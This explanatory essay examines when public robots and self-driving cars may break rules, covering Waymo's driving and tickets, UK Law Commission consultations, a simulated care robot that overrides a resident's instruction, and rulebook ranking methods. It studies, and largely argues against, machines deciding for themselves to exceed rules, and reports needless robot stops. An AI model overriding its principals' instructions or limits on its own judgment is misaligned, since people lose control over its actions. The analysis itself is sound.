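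David Margines, another Waymo product manager, gave a second reason. Assertive drivers are more predictable, he said, according to the San Francisco news site SFist, because they do what other people on the road expect. This is plausible for drivers, since someone following a car that hesitates at a clear junction may well run into the back of it. The halting robot at the airport shows how a needless stop can also confuse everybody nearby. Margines added that, according to the company's data, behaving more like human drivers had made the cars safer.

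People in the city noticed the change during 2025. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw them anticipate much more and drive much more assertively. SFist mentions cars that started rolling forward at a crossing when a pedestrian had almost reached the other side. Bindley describes one that pulled away from a multi-lane four-way stop alongside the car next to it, instead of waiting its turn, and then changed lanes without signalling. A driver saw two Waymos switch lanes together in a tunnel and compared them to aggressive New York taxis. The passenger who had avoided going downtown was now happy to go, although some of the gaps felt very small to her.

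Marc Schreiber was less pleased. He was walking over a crossing in front of a stopped Waymo, and it started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. He told Bindley that it took him "off guard". Schreiber had learned to expect these cars to wait, so the new behaviour was less predictable to him, even if it was more predictable to the driver behind. A company should probably tell pedestrians when it changes how its cars behave around them.

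Waymo also said that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is a strong safety record, but the 100 million miles Waymo cited include driving from before the change, so the figure can't show whether the change made the cars safer. The individual stories can't show this either, because people are more likely to remember a pushy robotaxi than one that drove past normally.

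The change does make Millard-Ball's prediction less alarming. A car can be firmer about taking its turn or joining a gap in traffic and still brake for anybody who steps in front of it. Pedestrians can still force it to stop, but they can no longer count on it to hang back when they are only near the kerb. Similarly, a cleaning robot could keep moving slowly along one side of a corridor while people walk down the other, and stop only if somebody is about to cross its path.

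### Who waits, for how long, and who can't go round

A considerate robot has to take account of everyone its choices delay, including people it can't detect. When a delivery robot stops, the customer waits for lunch and the people behind it on the pavement may have to squeeze past. If it carries on, the person in front has to move. The airport robots' stops show that choosing to stand still also inconveniences people, although engineers tend to treat it as the safe default.

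The length of the delay matters too, but the total delay isn't enough to judge a robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot working in a station passage slows 300 people by two seconds each. Together they lose ten minutes, but most of them won't remember being slowed. Another robot blocks a ramp, and one person in a wheelchair waits for two minutes at the edge of a busy road. Her delay is a fifth of the total in the passage, yet almost anybody would say the second robot behaved worse.

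In Pittsburgh in 2019, a delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement after she had crossed a busy junction. Policy Options quotes her as saying she was "sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green". A pedestrian on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot, but the ramp was her only way out of the traffic. The considerate thing was for the robot to move off the ramp at once, even if that made a delivery late, because stopping would have left her way blocked.

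Blind people can be in a similar position. Policy Options lists a higher risk of tripping, damage to canes, and guide dogs that struggle to get around the robots. Poor pavements make these problems worse. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco found 14-inch kerbs and missing ramps in one Los Angeles neighbourhood. Where a block has only one usable ramp, a person may have to turn back to get round the robot.

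Coco also provides a better example, in which consideration hardly interferes with the job. Its robots already record obstacles such as fallen scooters and roadworks for their own navigation. In April 2026, the company announced that it would pass this information to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, which can warn a user about ten metres before the obstacle. The robots don't have to stop or make a detour to do this. Sharing the information doesn't excuse a robot that becomes an obstacle itself.

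Knowing who is able to step aside would help a robot. *Walking with Robots* recommends that robots learn to recognise groups, queues and different kinds of people. Recognising queues seems worthwhile, but sorting individuals by how easily they can move is riskier. A camera might detect a wheelchair or a white cane, but it would miss a bad heart or dizziness, and many people would dislike having a machine assess their bodies.

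Designers can avoid much of this by making rules about places. Where anyone would find it difficult to go round the robot, such as on ramps, in doorways and at narrow gaps, it should wait outside until it can get all the way through without stopping. On a wide pavement, it can reasonably keep moving slowly and let people walk past. The operator can also choose when the robot works. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a job that takes over 13 hours with 30 people passing every minute takes 44 minutes with one person passing every minute, which is a good reason to send the robot out at night, as the airport cleaners preferred.

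## Law against safety, kindness and convenience: may a robot break a rule?

Sending the path cleaner out at night keeps it out of people's way, but the council may only let it work during the day. If the path is crowded from morning to evening, the operator has a reason to break the rule about hours. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what the robot would achieve by breaking it.

A robot could sometimes prevent harm by breaking a rule. For example, a robotaxi might drive onto an empty pavement to avoid a child who has run into the road. It might also break a rule to be considerate, such as by crossing a solid centre line to give a cyclist more room, or to do its job, such as by stopping illegally where a passenger is waiting. An argument for saving the child doesn't justify stopping illegally for the passenger, who could probably walk round the corner. If she can't walk that far,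 though, the illegal stop is considerate as well as useful.

The law can also require too little. A car may pass a cyclist uncomfortably closely where no law sets a minimum distance, or wait for its next booking in the last loading bay outside a pharmacy. These cases are easier because the car can slow down or park elsewhere without breaking any law. But the law also limits extra caution. California forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic, unless safety requires it, and police there once stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it.

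### Illegal stops in San Francisco

Waymo's cars received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines for these tickets came to $957,008, or about $115 each. In 2024, the cars received 589 tickets.

Much of the increase comes from the growth of the fleet. According to heise online's *Waymo*, the company had about 300 cars in the city in 2024, which is two tickets per car. It now has more than 1,200 in the whole Bay Area, and at the 2026 rate each would receive about six a year, roughly triple the 2024 figure. A busier car makes more stops, so this rise doesn't show that the software has become more prone to breaking rules.

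Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told reporters that the cars take "the safest action available" while picking up or dropping off passengers (NewsNation), which is when they got many of the tickets. This is plausible for some stops, since a passenger may well be safer getting out at a no-parking kerb than in a legal space across a busy road. But Carscoops reports that 138 of the 2024 tickets were for ignoring street-cleaning restrictions, and blocking a street sweeper doesn't seem to protect anyone. Another 124 were for obstructing traffic (Dnistran, 2025, *Waymo’s Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco*).

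Much also depends on the word "available". If the company lets the car consider only places within 20 metres of the passenger, an illegal one may be the safest of them, even though a legal space round the corner would be safer. Cyclists are at risk as well as the passenger, since a car in a bike lane forces them out into the traffic. It seems fairest to say that most of these stops break the rules for the sake of the job, and that safety is a good reason for some of them.

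### Exceptions inside the law

A robot that departs from one rule may still be obeying the law, because traffic law contains many exceptions. Dutch law, in which most rules are short and concrete, is one example. Drivers must not block a junction, but a police officer's order to stop in one takes priority. Traffic lights override priority signs, and temporary signs override permanent ones. A yellow light means stop, unless the car is too close to stop reasonably. Other rules contain open terms that need interpreting on the spot. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and may use a motorway's hard shoulder only in an emergency.

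Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act 1994 ranks above the detailed regulations and forbids endangering or impeding traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it can override a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger. Legislators need a clause like this because they want traffic to be safe and efficient, and they can't list every situation in which a sensible rule leads to a crash. The clause is awkward for programmers because a car could follow every specific rule and still break the law.

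In Britain, section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 forbids driving on a pavement except to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. In England and Wales, the older ban in section 72 of the Highway Act 1835 has no such exception. A driver there who mounts the pavement to save a life therefore has a defence under the 1988 Act but, on paper, none under the 1835 Act.

British law already makes an exception for the cyclist case. The Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, provided the road is clear. A considerate robotaxi that crossed the line to pass a cyclist would therefore often be acting legally.

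### What the Law Commissions asked

Human drivers can usually handle such gaps in the law with common sense, but somebody has to decide in advance what a self-driving car will do. In a joint consultation paper published in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians.

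The commissions received 124 responses about mounting the pavement. Seventy would let a car do so to make way for an emergency vehicle, 64 to avoid a collision and 46 to keep traffic flowing, according to the analysis on the Scottish Law Commission's website. Avoiding a collision came second perhaps because a car making way for an ambulance can creep onto the kerb, while a car avoiding a collision has to swerve at speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, argued that swerving would very rarely be the best option in a 30 mph zone, and that the car's sensors might miss someone coming out of a garden. Respondents chose themselves, and many were insurers, developers or safety groups, so these numbers don't measure British public opinion.

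The question about speeding arose because British police generally penalise drivers only when they exceed the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The 123 respondents split about evenly over whether self-driving cars should have the same leeway. The RAC, a motoring organisation, also polled 2,201 motorists, of whom 85% would let the cars speed for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and 68% to keep traffic flowing.

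Professor Phil Goodwin opposed any leeway, saying that it existed to allow for inaccurate speedometers and brief lapses of attention, neither of which applies to a self-driving car. Transport Systems Catapult added that manufacturers would compete to use the whole margin, so its upper end would become the new limit. These objections are strong because a company that sets its whole fleet to 33 mph is in effect raising the speed limit, unlike a driver who drifts up to that speed by mistake.

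The third question caused the most anger. About 60 of the 125 respondents strongly opposed letting a car edge through pedestrians if anyone who stood still might get hurt, and about 30 were in favour, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, who studies how self-driving cars and pedestrians negotiate, said a car needs a "credible threat" of hitting people or otherwise making them worse off. Without one, pedestrians would take priority every time, much as Millard-Ball predicted.

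Fox's argument doesn't require the car to touch anybody. Apollo Vehicle Safety, another respondent, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately making contact. A car that creeps forward and stops short of contact will get through most groups, because most people move. The consultation paper gives the example of a group standing around an injured person in the road. A car should not creep towards that group, but it might not recognise the situation.

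The commissions' final report, published in January 2022, recommended a new Act. McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, describes a shift from holding the human driver accountable towards approving vehicles beforehand and monitoring them on the road. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act requires self-driving cars to travel safely and legally, but counts a car as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. It therefore accepts that the cars will sometimes break traffic rules. It doesn't list the occasions when a car may mount a pavement, and leaves ministers to set out the safety principles in more detail.

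### Prosocial rule breaking

Some computer scientists want machines to decide for themselves when to break a rule. They borrow the idea of prosocial rule breaking, which means deliberately breaking a rule for someone else's benefit. Morrison, a management researcher, introduced the term in *Doing the Job Well* (2006) to describe employees who break their organisation's rules mainly to benefit the organisation or one of its stakeholders. She identified three types from interviews: breaking rules to work more efficiently, to help a colleague and to serve a customer better.

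*Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) reports that 60% of the rule-breaking cases in Morrison's study had prosocial motives. *Breaking rules for the right reasons?* (Dahling, Chau and colleagues, 2010) instead reports that about 64% of Morrison's participants could describe a time when they had broken a rule for such motives. Neither figure shows that most rule breaking at work is kind, especially as people probably prefer to tell an interviewer about the times they broke rules for kind reasons. Dahling and colleagues also found that employees who said they broke rules for prosocial reasons tended to get lower performance ratings from supervisors and co-workers.

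Morrison's definition is too broad for public robots. A robotaxi that blocks a bike lane to collect a passenger is serving a customer and saving its company time, so it would count as prosocial on both grounds. The employees Morrison describes also broke their employers' rules, which the employers could waive, whereas a robotaxi company can't waive the traffic laws that protect cyclists.

Ramanayake and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every situation a machine will meet on an open road, so any list of rules and exceptions will sometimes give the wrong answer. They propose giving the machine a set of rules and a separate process that can contest them. In their example, a car can avoid an accident only by crossing a double white line, and software that strictly enforces the rules would stop it. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical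 Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, add that the process should recognise that being late for work is not a good enough reason to break a rule. They want it to learn from good drivers which reasons are good enough.

### The care robot outside the bathroom

In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur tested the idea in a simulated home. A robot follows an elderly resident and records her activities, but she tells it not to follow her into the bathroom. She spends ten minutes there on average, with a standard deviation of five. If she stays longer, she may have fallen or she may be having a bath.

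The software decides what to do in five steps:

1. The robot lists its options, which are to stay outside, go in or recharge its battery.
2. A rule checker marks the options that break a rule. Going in would disobey the resident's instruction.
3. Another module scores each option for her autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability. Obeying her scores 1 for autonomy, and disobeying her scores −0.7.
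4. The software looks up the three most similar cases in a database of expert opinions, to find out whether experts would accept the option and why.
5. A final module compares this advice with the robot's "character", which its owner sets in advance. Here wellbeing gets 9 out of 10, while autonomy and availability get 3 each. The module can then approve an option that breaks a rule.

For a resident in good health, the wellbeing score for staying outside is

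W = 2 / (1 + e^(*k*(*T* − 30)/2)) − 1,

where *T* is the number of 30-second steps since the robot last saw her, and *k* rises with the number of past emergencies. The score begins above zero, reaches zero after 15 minutes and then falls towards −1.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that always obeyed the rules and one that only added up the scores. The table shows when each robot went into the bathroom, in steps from the start of the simulation. It leaves out a low-battery case, in which the score-adding robot left for its charger at once and the other two waited until step 26.

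| Situation | Obedient robot | Score-adding robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 10-minute stay | Never | Never | Never |
| Resident never comes out | Never | Step 271 | Step 43 |
| Resident stays 20 minutes but is fine | Never | Never | Step 43 |
| 10-minute stay, three past emergencies | Never | Step 82 | Step 23 |

The rule-bending robot clearly did best when the resident never came out. The obedient robot would have left her on the floor indefinitely, and the score-adding robot waited nearly two hours longer than the rule-bending one.

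The robot did worst when the resident was only taking her time, because it went in unnecessarily, as Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge. It enters the bathroom about 15 minutes after she does, one standard deviation above the average length of her visits. If those lengths follow a bell curve, about one ordinary visit in six lasts longer than that. If she used the bathroom six times a day, the robot would go in about once a day.

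Ramanayake and Nallur count the last case as a success because the robot responded to her medical history. But they describe her stay as a normal ten minutes, and step 23 is only about five minutes after she went in, so this was probably another needless intrusion. After five minutes, the formula also scores staying outside at about 0.53 for a resident with no past emergencies and almost 1 for one with three, which oddly implies that the second resident is safer. The robot presumably went in despite this score because of the expert cases. The formulas were only meant for the simulation, but the example shows how easily a mistake can go unnoticed in a set of plausible scores.

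Much of the dilemma arises because the designers gave the robot no option to knock, as a human carer would. A written exception could require the robot to call through the door after 15 minutes and go in if nobody answered. That would cover both the fall and the long bath without giving the robot any power to bend rules.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a later simulation that gives the robot gentler options. A resident says she will take her medicine and doesn't. The rules require the robot to report this to a care worker, but it can also remind her again or just record the missed dose. The simulation included four robots with different characters. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four obeyed the rule and reported it. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, three of them never called the care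 worker.

Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour in six situations on a scale from 1 to 5, and only one of the 48 ratings was below 3. However, Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take account of each robot's character, its rules and the expert advice. High ratings may therefore mean only that a robot acted consistently with its settings.

We can't learn much about streets from either simulation. The resident gave the instruction about the bathroom herself, and she benefits if the robot wisely ignores it. But when a car mounts a pavement, the risk falls on pedestrians who had no part in the decision.

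### The case for strict obedience

People can plan around a robot more easily if it always follows the published rules. Parents let children walk on a pavement because cars are supposed to stay off it, and they would have to reconsider if a car might swerve onto it after some calculation. But people also rely on exceptions. An ambulance driver expects the car in front to pull over, even if it has to put a wheel on the kerb. Predictability is therefore a reason to keep exceptions few and public rather than ban them.

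Democratic authority is a more serious consideration. Legislators answer to voters for traffic law, while a robotaxi company answers mainly to its shareholders. Fox told the Law Commissions that a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown interest in making its self-driving cars behave to match. Legislators also wrote exceptions to the law, and didn't intend a car to block an ambulance. A car may therefore use exceptions that legislators made or would plainly accept, but its maker has no right to invent others.

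Machines may also misjudge when an exception applies. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety doubted that a car could assess both the road and the pavement quickly enough to swerve safely. Obeying the rules takes judgement too, since a car has to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it. But wrongly mounting the pavement is worse than wrongly staying on the road and braking, as everyone expects a car to do, because it endangers people who thought they were safe. It makes sense to demand more evidence for exceptions like this, or to allow them only at walking pace. One transport association suggested a limit of 5 km/h for mounting a pavement.

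A human driver who wrongly makes an exception to a rule makes that mistake once, but a company can copy it into thousands of cars. It can copy excessive caution too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Because errors can be copied so widely, it makes sense to test any new behaviour on a few cars first, whether it makes them more or less cautious.

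### The case for exceptions

Ramanayake and colleagues are right that rules are too general to fit every case, but supporters of strict obedience can answer that this generality is partly why rules are useful. A speed limit works because a police officer doesn't have to argue with each driver about whether the road was empty. If every company could decide when a limit served no purpose, the limit would protect nobody. But this argument is much stronger for everyday speeding than for rare emergencies, where one exception hardly weakens the rule.

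The law often excuses people who break a rule out of necessity, as section 34 does for saving life. It would be strange to hold a machine to a stricter standard when the life at stake is the same. However, we tend to excuse human drivers because they have to act quickly and under pressure, while a programmer has months to think. The Parliamentary Advisory Council found it hard to see how a manufacturer could escape liability for deliberately programming a car to break the law. But section 34 excuses the driver because of the emergency, whether or not she panicked, so a programmer who plans for that emergency is applying the law.

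Following a rule rigidly can also injure people. The National Physical Laboratory told the commissions that a ban on mounting the pavement might be dangerous if emergency vehicles couldn't pass. Living Streets Hackney, a pedestrian group, opposed any exception and replied that the cars should drive slowly enough never to need to. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort for early self-driving cars, but expected this to become unnecessary once emergency vehicles could send cars early warnings. Lower speeds and early warnings would both help, but neither makes room for an ambulance on a narrow street already full of cars.

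These arguments make a good case for breaking a rule to prevent serious harm when the robot can do so without endangering anybody else. They are weaker when the aim is to be considerate, because the robot can usually wait. A car can stay behind the cyclist until the road widens. They give almost no support to breaking a rule to get the job done, because the alternative to an illegal stop is generally a longer walk or a later pickup.

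### Exceptions that regulators write

Regulators, rather than manufacturers, could decide when robots may break a rule. Many respondents to the Law Commissions wanted government to settle such ethical questions, and one said they were too big for manufacturers to "wing it". Wayve, a British self-driving company, said that any ethics policy of its own would follow from national law on matters like driving on pavements. Leaving the decision to regulators would give the exceptions democratic authority and make them the same for every company's cars. FiveAI, another developer, suggested that a code should state the required outcome, such as keeping the risk to pedestrians below a set maximum, and let engineers decide how to achieve it.

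Regulators can't foresee everything either, and they are slow. One respondent also warned that companies might capture the regulator and get the exceptions they wanted. But manufacturers can find out where an exception might be needed without letting their cars act on it. Ramanayake and colleagues point out that if the rule-contesting process would repeatedly override a rule, the rule may need changing. A company could run that process in the background, with no control over the car, and send the regulator a record of each time the process would have broken a rule. The regulator could then compare these cases with what happened and write an exception where obeying the rule had done harm.

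Transport for West Midlands suggested requiring a report each time an existing exception is used, so that an independent body could investigate. This would be practical for mounting a pavement to avoid a collision, which should be extremely rare, but far too much work for thousands of passenger stops.

San Francisco could write a rule that lets robotaxis stop for two minutes in some no-parking zones but keeps them out of bike lanes and away from bus stops. It could instead decide that passengers should walk to a legal space. Waymo can treat a ticket of about $115 as an ordinary business expense, so the city could raise the fines until the company sends passengers there.

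## Ranking the rules: rulebooks and a worked example

Once a regulator decides that one rule should give way to another, engineers still have to write that decision into the robot's software. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for the self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. Their "rulebook" is a set of rules with violation scores and a ranking, which can be incomplete, of which rules matter more.

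A violation score is a number that says how badly a course of action breaks a rule, with zero meaning full compliance. How the score is defined matters because the car will sometimes have to break the rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and every speeding car scores 1, however fast it goes. A car that has to exceed the limit for a moment then can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time the car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by its highest excess speed. Ten seconds at 50 km/h is worse than four seconds at 65 km/h if only time counts (10 against 4), but better if excess speed counts too (50 against 80).

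For collisions with people, the score is the kinetic energy the car transfers to their bodies, so braking still improves the score when the car can't avoid hitting someone. No outcome is ruled out altogether, so if every available outcome is terrible, the car has to take the least terrible one.

To compare two outcomes *x* and *y*, write *r*(*x*) for the score of *x* on rule *r*. Then *x* is at least as good as *y*, written *x* ≲ *y*, if

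for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

*x* can break some rules worse than *y* does and still be at least as good as *y*, provided that for each of those rules it does better than *y* on a more important one. If *y* is not also at least as good as *x*, then *x* is strictly better.

When the rules form a single line from most to least important, outcomes are compared the way words are put in alphabetical order. The top rule decides, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie. Computer scientists call this a lexicographic order. If two rules are not ranked against each other, and one outcome breaks the first while another breaks the second, neither outcome is better and the robot may choose either. Censi and colleagues want this freedom because it lets a regulator settle the important questions and leave the others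 to the manufacturer. They also prove that the preferences are never circular, with *x* better than *y*, *y* better than *z* and *z* better than *x*.

### The double line

In their simplest example, a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop can either stay in its lane and hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line and miss it. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses. Ramanayake and colleagues wanted a separate process to contest the rule in such cases, but here the ranking is enough to decide.

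Censi and colleagues then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so the car will hit something either way. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that somebody else causes. The car now stays in its lane, because it would be to blame for a crash on the wrong side of the road.

A version of this was tested on nuTonomy's planning software. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the software was given false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority,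 it stayed in its lane, even though it would crash at a higher speed there.

This has some merit, since the driver in the other lane has done nothing wrong. But the ranking doesn't account for how much faster the crash in the car's own lane would be. The car would stay in its lane even if that crash were likely to kill someone and a crash in the other lane would only dent a bumper.

### Four ways past an obstacle

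Another example shows the effect of an incomplete ranking. An obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car has four possible trajectories. A score of 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
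| c: go round it | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: go round it more widely | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank in the middle and are not ranked against each other. Trajectory a is then worse than all the others, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since b goes too close to the obstacle and c leaves the lane, so the car may take either.

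A designer can settle this by ranking the two middle rules. If lane keeping matters more, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance matters more, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car goes round. When Censi and colleagues gave their planner a parked vehicle to overtake, it kept the car in its lane under one ranking and took it across the boundary under the other.

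### Extending a rulebook

Censi and colleagues allow three ways of extending a rulebook:

- **Priority refinement** ranks two rules that had no ranking between them, as with lane keeping and clearance.
- **Rule aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- **Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the others.

They prove that none of these reverses an existing strict preference. A new rule at the bottom can only separate outcomes that tied on every other rule, whereas a new rule at the top could overturn any existing preference. For example, if the designer of the four-trajectory rulebook put a rule against splashing pedestrians above the rest, and trajectory c went through a puddle, c would no longer be one of the best trajectories and would rank below a.

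Aggregation combines rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which lets the planner choose between two outcomes when each does better on a different rule. The ranking alone can't decide such cases. In one of the experiments, the car had to change lanes before a junction, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planner added a score for changing lanes too near the junction to a score for turning sharply, and the path it chose depended on the weight of the turning score.

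These operations suit a system in which regulators set some priorities and companies set others. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician who helped develop rulebooks, gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to people and property first. The manufacturer could still decide whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb.

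The number of rules is manageable, at least for a company. NuTonomy's software had about 15 in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, sorted into about a dozen ranked groups. They thought human safety clearly belonged at the top, but the rest of the order was open to discussion. They wanted the public, not engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, through national regulation.

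### Finding the best plan

A rulebook gives a way to compare plans, but the robot also has to find good ones quickly. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) first look for a way to drive that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, they relax the least important rules and try again, working upwards until they find a solution. Their method needs a complete ranking, though it allows ties. A regulator could also use it to judge a recorded drive, which fails if the software can find another trajectory that breaks the rules less badly according to the ranking.

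So far we have assumed that the planner knows what each plan would lead to, but a real car has to guess what everyone else will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a measure of risk, such as the average score or the average over the worst few per cent of cases. Each rule also has a threshold below which its risk counts as zero, so less important rules can influence the choice of plan once the risks for the more important ones are low enough.

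Wongpiromsarn's later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), presents an algorithm that searches for a plan one rule at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The algorithm divides the possible plans into boxes and tests the plan at the centre of each. It assumes a known limit on how fast the risk can change between similar plans. Suppose the plan at the centre of a box has a risk of 5, the corners are 0.2 units away, and the risk changes by at most 10 per unit. Every plan in that box then has a risk between 3 and 7. If the algorithm has already found a plan with a risk of 2, it can discard the whole box. It splits the widest remaining boxes until the time for that rule runs out, then takes the surviving plans on to the next rule.

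The result is a plan and, for each rule, a proven limit on how far the plan falls short of the best one still available at that stage. The proof depends on the assumed rate of change, which may be hard to establish for real traffic. It also needs a complete ranking of the rules. Any rulebook's ranking can be completed without contradicting it, but someone has to decide how to order the rules it leaves unranked against each other.

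One of her tests is a simulated motorway merge. Avoiding collisions comes first, then not making the car behind brake, then keeping a three-second gap, then comfort. She combines the collision scores for the cars in front and behind by taking the larger one. Strictly speaking, Censi and colleagues don't allow this kind of aggregation, because improving the smaller score doesn't change the combined score.

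Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) treats each plan as a path through a network and each rule as a quantity to minimise, with only some of these quantities ranked. The 2026 IEEE IV conference on intelligent vehicles included a full-day workshop on rulebooks.

### The path cleaner and the wheelchair user

Nearly all this work is about cars, but the method applies just as well to the council's path cleaner. Suppose the robot is near the end of its shift on a narrow path when a wheelchair user comes the other way. It has four options:

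| Option | Seconds it blocks her | Metres left uncleaned | Seconds on private land | Minutes past permitted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wait, and leave the last stretch | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C: pull onto private land | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D: wait, and finish late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Blocking her is a failure of consideration, assuming no local law requires the robot to give way. Leaving part of the path dirty is a failure to do the job. The other two columns list breaches of the law.

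An obvious way to build the rulebook is to rank Loke's three layers. Suppose the council puts the law first, then consideration, then the job. The robot rejects C and D because they break legal rules and the other options don't. B is better than A because it doesn't block anybody. The robot therefore waits and leaves ten metres uncleaned, which seems right.

If the robot ranks the job first, the law second and consideration third, it rejects B because B leaves the path dirty. Of the remaining options, only A is legal, so the robot carries on and blocks her.

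If consideration ranks first, the job second and the law third, the robot rejects A because it blocks her and B because it leaves the path dirty. C and D break different legal rules, one about private land and the other about working hours. Unless the council ranks one of these rules above the other, neither option is better, and the robot may choose either.

There are six possible orders, but they give only three results, because each option causes trouble in just one layer. The robot always ends up sacrificing whichever layer comes last:

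| Layer ranked last | Robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Job | B |
| Consideration | A |
| Law | C or D |

### Why ranking whole layers fails

Now suppose there is broken glass on the last ten metres, so the robot can't leave them uncleaned and B is no longer available. The robot could let the wheelchair user through by spending five seconds on somebody's driveway, but that would be illegal. If the law ranks first, A is the only option left, and the robot carries on. It would do the same if this blocked her for 20 minutes, or for as long as its battery lasted, because the comparison ends at the first layer, before consideration is taken into account.

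Changing the order of the layers changes who suffers but doesn't fix the problem. Putting consideration first has the opposite fault, because the robot would spend an hour on private land or work until three in the morning to save one pedestrian one second. If the job came first, the robot would block her for an hour to avoid leaving a single metre dirty.

The layers group requirements by source, which has little to do with how serious they are. Legal violations range from finishing two minutes late to driving into a lane where people are working. Inconsiderate behaviour ranges from being slightly in somebody's way to stranding a wheelchair user in the road, as the Pittsburgh robot did. Any ranking of whole layers must therefore put some trivial requirements above some grave ones. Loke never ranks the layers outright, so this objection doesn't apply to Loke.

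The result would also depend on local law. If the path cleaner had to yield to pedestrians, as delivery robots do in Florida, A would break a legal rule too. With B unavailable and the legal rules unranked, the law-first order would give no answer, although the woman would still be stuck.

### Ranking single rules

The council could rank the four rules individually, for example with staying off private land first, then not blocking people, then keeping to permitted hours, then cleaning. This places one legal rule above consideration and another below it, which is impossible when ranking whole layers. The robot chooses B, or D if there is glass on the path. Finishing two minutes late is surely the least bad of the remaining options.

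One drawback is that adding rules greatly increases the number of rankings to choose between. Four rules have 24 complete rankings, which a council could discuss in an afternoon. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for self-driving cars, uses 19 rules and reports more than 10^35 possible orders. That count must include orders that leave some rules tied or unranked against each other, because 19 rules have only about 10^17 complete rankings. Either number is far too large for a council to discuss every option.

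Chang and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. Ranking these groups makes more sense than ranking Loke's layers, since rules in one group tend to be similarly important. But the best order depends on the situation. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road compliance, and a car with weak brakes should rank precautions higher.

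Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human preferences from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), in which people judged pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. A single order of the rules for all scenarios agreed with the human preference in about 81% of comparisons. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 86%, but some of this improvement was inevitable because they chose those orders to fit the human preferences. The 81% is already good, since a typical person agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

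When several pedestrians came close to the car, the standard order favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The scores recorded the distance but not who was responsible for it.

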